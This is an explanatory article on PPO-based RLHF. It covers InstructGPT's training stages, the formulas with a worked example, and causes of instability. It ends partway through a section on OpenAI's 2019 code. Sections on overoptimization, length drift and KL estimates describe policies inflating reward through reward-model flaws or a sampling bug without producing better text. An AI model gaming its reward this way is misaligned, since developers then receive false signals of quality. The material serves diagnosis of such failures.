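# PPO know-how and open RLHF libraries after ChatGPT

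## What does PPO-based RLHF train, and in what steps?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make an assistant, developers train it further, first on example answers and then on people's judgements of model-written answers. The best-known form of RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for the second step. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

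When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the general training method was already public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) had described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward model training, and PPO. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

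In December 2022, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, published the explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which listed OpenAI's TensorFlow code from 2019 and three newer PyTorch libraries, TRL, trlX and RL4LMs. The 2019 code came from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Its public version worked only with a model of 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. trlX looked more promising because the explainer said its interface was ready for models of 33 billion parameters, but the explainer cited no chat assistant trained with it. In July 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance still complained in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that open-source implementations were absent, and they called the stable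 training of RLHF a puzzle.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

In the SFT stage, labelers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The finished SFT model is the starting point for PPO and the reference for measuring how far PPO has moved the model.

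In the second stage, labelers compare responses instead of writing them. Absolute scores work badly because different people use a scale differently, and Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to get consistent fine-grained scores even in early experiments. Ouyang and colleagues instead had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

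The reward model learns to predict these comparisons. It is a language model without its last layer, the one that produces token probabilities. A new layer in its place outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a whole response $y$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

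where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is the model's probability that the labeler prefers $y_w$. If both responses get the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31; if it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31.

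This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. They also found that comparisons from the same ranking are too similar to treat as separate data. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

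The third stage optimises against the reward model's score, even though the reward model often mispredicts labelers' choices. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their training group 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the reward model was about as reliable as another labeler.

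### The four models of the PPO stage

PPO uses four models and needs prompts but no further human labels. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now a policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given state. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of around 50,000. An episode ends with the EOS token, which marks the end of the response, and the reward model gives its score only then.

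| Model | Starts as | Does PPO change it? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | The responses; this is the model that developers keep |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Token probabilities from which to measure the policy's drift |
| Reward model | Model trained on the comparisons | No | One score for each complete response |
| Critic | Reward model | Yes | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come |

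The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because they have the same architecture and usually start from the same parameters. The reward model scores a finished response. The critic, which many papers call the value function, predicts from a partial response how much reward will follow if the current policy generates the rest. PPO uses these predictions as the baseline for evaluating individual tokens.

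The critic can share the policy's network or be a separate model. Ziegler and colleagues' code attached it to the policy as an extra output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI, used a critic with entirely separate parameters, because updates to a shared critic could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. With a separate critic, four large models have to fit in memory. Developers of later libraries worked to reduce this memory use. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, largely avoids the problem because it has no critic and no separate reward model.

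### One PPO iteration

An iteration begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples a response to each one, token by token, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each sampled token. These responses are the rollouts. The reward model then scores each prompt and response together.

The score alone would be a dangerous target. The reward model has only seen responses of the kind that people compared, and outside that range its scores may mean nothing. All the OpenAI papers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the reference model's (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The full reward for a response is

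$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the policy with parameters $\phi$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's summarization researchers named two purposes for it. It keeps the policy exploring, where it might otherwise collapse into a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned.

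The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits neatly into one part per token. With $y_t$ for token number $t$, $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$, and $T$ for the last position, each token receives the reward

$$R_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} r_\theta(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

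Each token's reward therefore includes its own share of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. If the policy samples a token to which it assigns a lower probability than the reference model does, the bracketed term is negative and the token gets a small bonus instead of a penalty. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the bracketed term equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

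Next comes the question of which tokens deserve credit for the result. The advantage of a token says how much better it turned out than the critic had predicted. PPO usually estimates it with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots:

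$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before token $t$, with $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$ because no reward follows the end of a response. The discount $\gamma$ lowers the weight of later rewards. OpenAI set it to 1 for language models so that a score at the end counts in full for the first token. The surprise $\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction before the token with the reward just received plus the new prediction. The advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds up this surprise and all later ones, weighting the surprise $l$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$.

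The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the temporal-difference error at token $t$, so it has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel out, and the estimate becomes the rewards actually received from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in the critic don't bias this estimate, but it is noisy because those rewards also depend on everything that happens later in the response. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

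The policy update then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. Rollouts are expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and with each step the policy moves further from the one that generated the data. PPO keeps track of this through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\phi) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

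in which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it generated the rollouts. The ratio starts at 1. The update maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\phi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\phi)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\phi),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, clip replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ by the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability until that probability has grown by 20%, and there it goes flat. For a negative advantage it goes flat once the probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if a good token has become less probable by accident, the clip does not apply and the gradient still pulls it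 back up.

Clipping removes the gradient that would push a token's probability ratio further past the limit, but the ratio can still exceed the limit because all tokens share the same parameters, so the gradient from one token can move another's ratio. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra reran OpenAI's 2019 code and found a largest ratio of 1.23 after two epochs of training, slightly above the nominal limit of 1.2.

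The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from a setting far from language models. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty (one very poor result pulled the average below zero). The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Researchers still applied the formula to language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as this objective with a learned critic and GAE.

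It may seem redundant to have both a clip and a KL penalty. They measure from different places, though. The clip compares the policy with itself at the start of the current batch, and the next batch resets it, so hundreds of permitted small steps could add up to a long journey. The KL penalty compares the policy with the SFT model from the first batch to the last. (The 2017 paper also contains a KL penalty, which is a source of confusion. That one measures distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and was an alternative to clipping that did somewhat worse.)

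Last, the critic learns from the same rollouts. Its parameters $\psi$ change so as to reduce the squared error

$$L^{V}(\psi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\gamma^l R_{t+l}$$

where $V_\psi(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction and $G_t$ is the reward that actually arrived from token $t$ onwards. Once both updates are done, the program throws the rollouts away, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next batch of prompts begins.

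### A response of three tokens

An example from Hugging Face's reproduction shows how the formulas fit together. The prompt is "usually" and the response consists of a comma, "he" and "would". After some training, the policy's log probabilities for these tokens differ from the reference model's by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. The comma's probability has fallen from 3.6% to 2.6%, that of "he" has barely changed, and that of "would" has nearly doubled from 2.1% to 3.9%. The reward model scores the response 0.4. We set $\beta$ to 0.15, the starting value in the 2019 code.

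The post prints the penalty with a plus sign, which must be a slip, since it describes the penalty as a way to discourage drift. Subtracting it, as Ziegler and colleagues' formula does, gives these token rewards:

$$R_1 = -0.15 \times (-0.3315) \approx 0.050$$

$$R_2 = -0.15 \times (-0.0426) \approx 0.006$$

$$R_3 = -0.15 \times 0.6351 + 0.4 \approx 0.305$$

Suppose that the critic predicted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before the three tokens, and that $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The advantages are easiest to compute backwards from the last token, because each one equals the temporal-difference (TD) error at that token plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage.

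| Token | Reward $R_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.050 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.150 | 0.150 + 0.95 × 0.111 ≈ 0.255 |
| "he" | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.006 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.106 | 0.106 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.111 |
| "would" | 0.305 | 0.3 | 0.305 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.005 | 0.005 |

All three advantages are positive, so the update pushes all three probabilities up. At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, and the push on a token's log probability is proportional to its advantage. The comma, with an advantage of 0.255, gets the strongest push. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes its gradient once its probability passes about 3.1%, which is still below the reference model's probability for it. "He", at 0.111, gets less than half the comma's push. "Would", at 0.005, gets about a fiftieth of it, so its probability barely changes.

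The KL penalty explains the result for "would". The score of 0.4 was 0.1 above the critic's last prediction, so without the penalty the token's advantage would have been 0.1. But the policy had already made "would" almost twice as likely as the reference model does, and the penalty for that, 0.095, reduces the advantage to 0.005. With the sign as printed in the post, the advantage would be 0.195, and training would reward the policy for moving further from the reference model.

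Only a fifth of the comma's large advantage (0.050) comes from its own reward. Most of the rest comes from the critic, whose prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.2 after the comma and to 0.3 after "he". GAE credits those rises to the tokens that preceded them, so if the critic is wrong, the credit goes to the wrong tokens. The rewards from each position onwards totalled 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305, so the critic's update raises its first prediction a good deal, its second somewhat, and its third hardly at all.

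OpenAI's 2019 code normalizes these raw advantages across each minibatch before the update, so a small positive advantage can become negative.

### What OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT's PPO stage

Ouyang and colleagues gave their PPO settings in an appendix. They trained every policy on 256,000 episodes, using about 31,000 distinct prompts. They split each batch of 512 responses at random into 8 minibatches of 64 and made one pass over each batch, for a total of 500 iterations and 4,000 gradient steps. The KL coefficient was 0.02, the clipping range was 0.2, the sampling temperature was 1, and rewards were not discounted. They warmed up the learning rate over the first 10 iterations, then held it constant, and kept a moving average of the policy's weights.

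Policies of all three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size initialized from it. This size was chosen partly to save compute and partly because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable to train, which made it a poor starting point for a critic.

Plain PPO made the model worse at some public language benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The team therefore changed the objective by mixing in gradients from ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight pretraining examples for every episode and a weight of 27.8 on the pretraining gradients. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way. The mixing largely reversed the benchmark declines and made little difference to labelers' preferences.

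A programmer rebuilding the third stage could take the batch sizes, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ from that appendix. It includes no value for $\lambda$ and nothing on whether or how to rescale rewards and advantages before an update.

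## Why is PPO unstable when the policy is a language model?

PPO training on a language model can fail in three places. The reward model may give high scores to bad responses, so PPO raises the score while making the assistant worse. The algorithm may make a poor update from an accurate score because its estimates are too noisy or its steps too large. Finally, the code may deviate from the published formulas, for instance by assigning the wrong probability to a token. The fix depends on the cause, so tuning the clipping range $\epsilon$ won't help if the reward model favours long answers, and neither will more preference data if the sampling code has a bug.

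### Overoptimization of the reward model

PPO trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. Overoptimization means raising the score past the point where people still find the responses better. Observing it directly would require human judgements at many stages of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

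The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,\big(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d\big), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R_{\text{RL}}$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The constant $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ sets the early gain, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$) sets how strongly the gain shrinks with distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably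 doesn't hold at the very start of training.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would still rise, though more slowly than the proxy.

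The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but in their experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty coefficient. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to other settings, and it comes from one environment with a model as the judge.

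Later work found the same rise and fall in methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the fit had half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. The effect of preference-data size is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but didn't produce an explicit law. The 1-billion-parameter models in a later reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work also overoptimized in ordinary PPO runs.

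### Length drift

A reward model can go wrong outside its training data by overrating long answers. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons it was trained on, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain came from length. They used Hugging Face's TRL library to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences).

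"A Long Way to Go" groups responses from before and after PPO by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide, and compares rewards within each bucket. The average gain within buckets, weighted by the number of responses in each, estimates how much PPO raised the reward other than by making responses longer.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
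|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because PPO lengthened the responses so much that few length buckets held responses from both models. With a KL coefficient three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not explained by length rose, but only to 15.1%.

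The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses produced longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description.

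Most of the problem seems to come from the reward models. Changes to the PPO stage often reduced length, but responses were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. Among responses to the same prompt, reward and length had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72. On Stack, the team balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing failed on WebGPT, where the reward model was right only 52.6% of the time. Length was also a persistent problem in the 2024 work on DPO, where a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix overoptimization.

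### One score for hundreds of tokens

PPO would face a hard estimation problem even with a perfect reward model. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) points out that the policy chooses among far more actions than in ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and receives a preference score only at the end of the response. PPO has to work out which of several hundred choices led to that score.

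An early token's advantage depends heavily on the critic. TRL's defaults, in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, are $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and responses of up to 53 tokens. In a 53-token response, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%, in the first token's advantage. With 300 tokens, the weight falls to less than one in a million. Apart from the KL penalties, the rest of that advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

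The critic's predictions are poor at first because it is usually initialized from the reward model, which learned to score only finished responses. The advantages for early tokens therefore consist almost entirely of the critic's errors. Normalizing the advantages can make this worse by scaling a batch of small errors up to the size of a real signal.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes that bias but adds noise. For example, if a good response contains one bad sentence, the update credits that sentence too. Sun argues from the structure of the problem and does not estimate how much damage an untrained critic does. The critic also can't be the only source of instability, since runs without one collapse too.

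### Two probabilities for the same token

Every probability ratio should be exactly 1 before the first gradient step, but in many current systems it isn't, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Both programs load the same parameters but round numbers and order their sums differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Suppose that the generating program gives a token a log probability of −1.6 (20.2%) and the training program gives it −1.4 (24.7%). The error of 0.2 alone produces a ratio of

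$$\rho_t = e^{-1.4-(-1.6)} = e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$$

which passes the usual clip limit of 1.2 before the policy has learned anything. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient. If the advantage is negative, the minimum in PPO's objective leaves the ratio unclipped, and the push downwards is 22% too strong. The same error thus cancels the lesson from a good token and exaggerates the lesson from a bad one.

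Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which tokens suffer most. If $p$ is the token's probability in the training program and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the starting ratio is

$$\rho_t = 1 + (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a token with 99% probability has a ratio of 1.003, while one with 5% probability has a ratio of 1.33. In their measurements, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, so large ratio errors concentrate on uncertain tokens. Errors were worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts are selected, and the error spreads through all the later layers.

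*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether such errors harm training. It introduced VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit, and compared it with a standard generator on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The runs were intended to differ only in the mismatch. With the standard generator, training reward rose for 280 steps, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, it reached 0.753.

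If the training side recomputes the old probabilities, every ratio starts at 1, but the responses still come from a slightly different policy. In a second experiment, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward with recomputation fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and ended near zero. With the generator's own probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

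These runs trained on automatically checked mathematics problems with REINFORCE and GRPO, two methods without a critic. They isolate the mismatch well but don't measure its effect in PPO with a learned reward model. GRPO uses the same clipped ratio as PPO, so the same mechanism applies to PPO. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) supports the finding. Making the generator's and trainer's probabilities identical raised the share of school mathematics problems solved at the first attempt from 0.60 to 0.73. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists less drastic remedies, such as capping extreme correction weights, reusing the generator's choice of experts during training, and using a 16-bit number format with finer rounding.

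### When the KL estimate turns negative

No program can enumerate every response that the policy might write, so programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that it did write. Let $u = \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

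$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = (u-1)-\log u$$

The penalty in InstructGPT's reward uses $k_1$, which has the right average but can be negative for a single token, as it was for two of the three tokens in the earlier example:

| Token | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | −0.332 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| "he" | −0.043 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "would" | 0.635 | 0.202 | 0.165 |

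Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a true divergence of 0.5, $k_2$ was 25% too high on average. The extra term in $k_3$ reduces noise, adds no bias because it averages zero, and keeps every estimate from going below zero. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) presents a newer estimator that also reduces noise without adding bias.

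A negative $k_1$ on one token is normal, and the average over a small batch can be negative by chance. But the true divergence can't be negative, so if the average stays negative over large batches, the tokens must not be coming from the distribution whose probabilities the program is using.

A minimum response length can cause this. Suppose that at some position the reference model gives 50% to the EOS token and 50% to continuing, while the policy gives 60% and 40%. If we sample from the policy's full distribution, $k_1$ is 0.182 60% of the time and −0.223 the other 40%, averaging 0.020. If the generation code blocks the EOS token until the response reaches the minimum length, the response always continues at this position, and $k_1$ is always −0.223.

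The reward subtracts $\beta$ times this estimate, so a negative estimate raises the reward. If the policy moves 90% of its probability to the blocked token, each continuation gives $k_1 = -1.61$. At TRL's default $\beta$ of 0.05, twenty such tokens add 1.6 points of reward, even if the text is no better. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning to write text that the reward model scores highly. (The FAQ says the policy lowers the probability of the EOS token, but that would make the estimate positive. The policy gets the extra reward by raising that probability.) Sampling only from the most probable tokens can have a similar effect, since the policy can flatten its distribution without changing which tokens are chosen.

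One user's logs, posted on Hugging Face's forum under the title *Unstable PPO training*, contain a KL estimate of −5529.82 and an average probability ratio above $10^{15}$. Such values clearly show that something is wrong, but with $k_3$ the warning sign would disappear. In the 60/40 example with the EOS token blocked, $k_3$ is 0.027, which looks healthy. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* says that on tokens from another source, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence.

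Schulman judged $k_3$ the better estimator. It is better for monitoring a correct program, but later work found problems with using it for training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward, as in InstructGPT, but collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward. Although $k_3$ has the right average, using it in the reward produces the wrong gradient. For a response of one token, the result is the gradient of the intended KL divergence minus the gradient of the reverse divergence, in which the two models are swapped. These gradients almost cancel when the policy is near the reference model, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy.

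The ranking was reversed when the estimator was put in the loss and differentiated directly. The gradient of $k_1$ then averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and some runs became unstable. Runs with $k_3$ in the loss remained stable, although its gradient is also biased.

### Why the reward curve doesn't identify the fault

Hugging Face tells TRL's users that the total reward, meaning the score minus the KL penalty, should keep going up if training works. A rise is necessary for success but is only weak evidence of it. If the total reward rises from 1 to 2, the responses may have become better, but they may also have become longer or exploit the reward model in some other way, as in the pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues describe. The score may also not have changed at all, because with $\beta = 0.05$, a faulty KL estimate of −20 per response adds 1 to the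 total reward.

A falling curve is just as ambiguous. It could mean a noisy critic, steps that are too large, mismatched probabilities, or a difference between two libraries' versions of the same optimizer. More specific checks separate the cases:

| Failure | Where it lies | Typical reward curve | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Reward model | Rises | Collect new human judgements of the responses |
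| Length drift | Mostly the reward model | Rises | Compare responses of similar length |
| Noisy credit assignment | Algorithm | Stalls or swings | Track the critic's prediction error |
| Mismatched probabilities | Code | Rises, then may collapse | Compare both programs' log probabilities token by token |
| Exploited KL estimate | Code | Rises | Plot the score and the $k_1$ penalty separately |

Averages can hide the fault even when users monitor the right metric. Hugging Face advises users to check that the mean probability ratio stays near 1. In the VeXact experiments on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the two programs' log probabilities was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1.0, enough to multiply a token's ratio by about 2.7. Under recomputation, the KL estimates between the old and new policies also stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although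 the reward had fallen by half by then.

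## Which details were found only in OpenAI's 2019 code?

The code that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues shows how to rescale rewards and advantages, which the InstructGPT paper doesn't explain. In October 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra at Hugging Face rebuilt that code in PyTorch. Following the example of an earlier list for PPO outside language, they listed about twenty implementation details, most with links to the relevant lines of code. The 2019 paper had mentioned some of these details, but others were only in the code. One of the most important was in neither the paper nor the code, because it came from TensorFlow's version of the Adam optimizer.

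### Rebuilding the code

By 2023 the original program, lm-human-preferences, was hard to run. OpenAI had archived it, and the README copied in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences* warns that the code may no longer work because OpenAI had moved its files to another cloud provider. Some of the training text was corrupted or missing, so the Hugging Face team substituted similar datasets, which may have changed the results somewhat.

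OpenAI had written the program for TensorFlow 1, and the team found only one kind of machine that could run it, with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs of 32 GB each. Amazon rented these machines for $31.21 an hour. A single V100 ran out of memory because the program can't split a large batch into pieces and add up their gradients. Eight V100s with 16 GB each ran out too. The newer A100 didn't work with TensorFlow 1 at all. (The team blames CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 8 on, but OpenAI's instructions call for CUDA 10.0, so the real limit was probably CUDA 11, which the A100 needs.)

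To compare the two programs, the team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code, along with its metrics for the first two epochs. Using the same data in both programs ruled out random sampling as the cause of any difference in the updates. The team also compared full training runs on two style tasks, in which the policy continues a book excerpt with 24 tokens that should be either cheerful or vividly descriptive. The learning curves were nearly identical. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report* plots these curves, and its labels show that the rebuilt program's runs used a custom copy of TensorFlow's Adam.

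Matching curves show that the rebuilt program contains everything needed for these tasks, but not that each detail is necessary. The team copied all the details together, and a run without one of them might have matched just as well. They report changing only two details individually, temperature in an informal test and Adam in a careful one. The reasons given below for the other details come mostly from the formulas.

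| Detail | In the 2019 paper | Only in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divide the logits by $T$ | Where the program does so |
| Position indices | Nothing | Padding doesn't advance the count |
| Critic's output layer | Nothing | All weights start at zero |
| Reward normalization | Mean 0, variance 1 | Once before and once after reward model training |
| Malformed responses | Fixed score of −1 | Shorten, score, then overwrite |
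| Whitening | Nothing | Rewards keep their mean, advantages lose it |
| Value clipping | Only implied, by naming the "PPO2" code | The use of it in this program |
| Adaptive KL controller | Full update rule | Starting value and horizon |
| Adam's epsilon | Nothing | Inherited from TensorFlow |

### Temperature and padding

A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used $T = 0.7$ for the style tasks. They described the division as a change to the model, so a programmer has to apply it both when sampling and when computing log probabilities for training.

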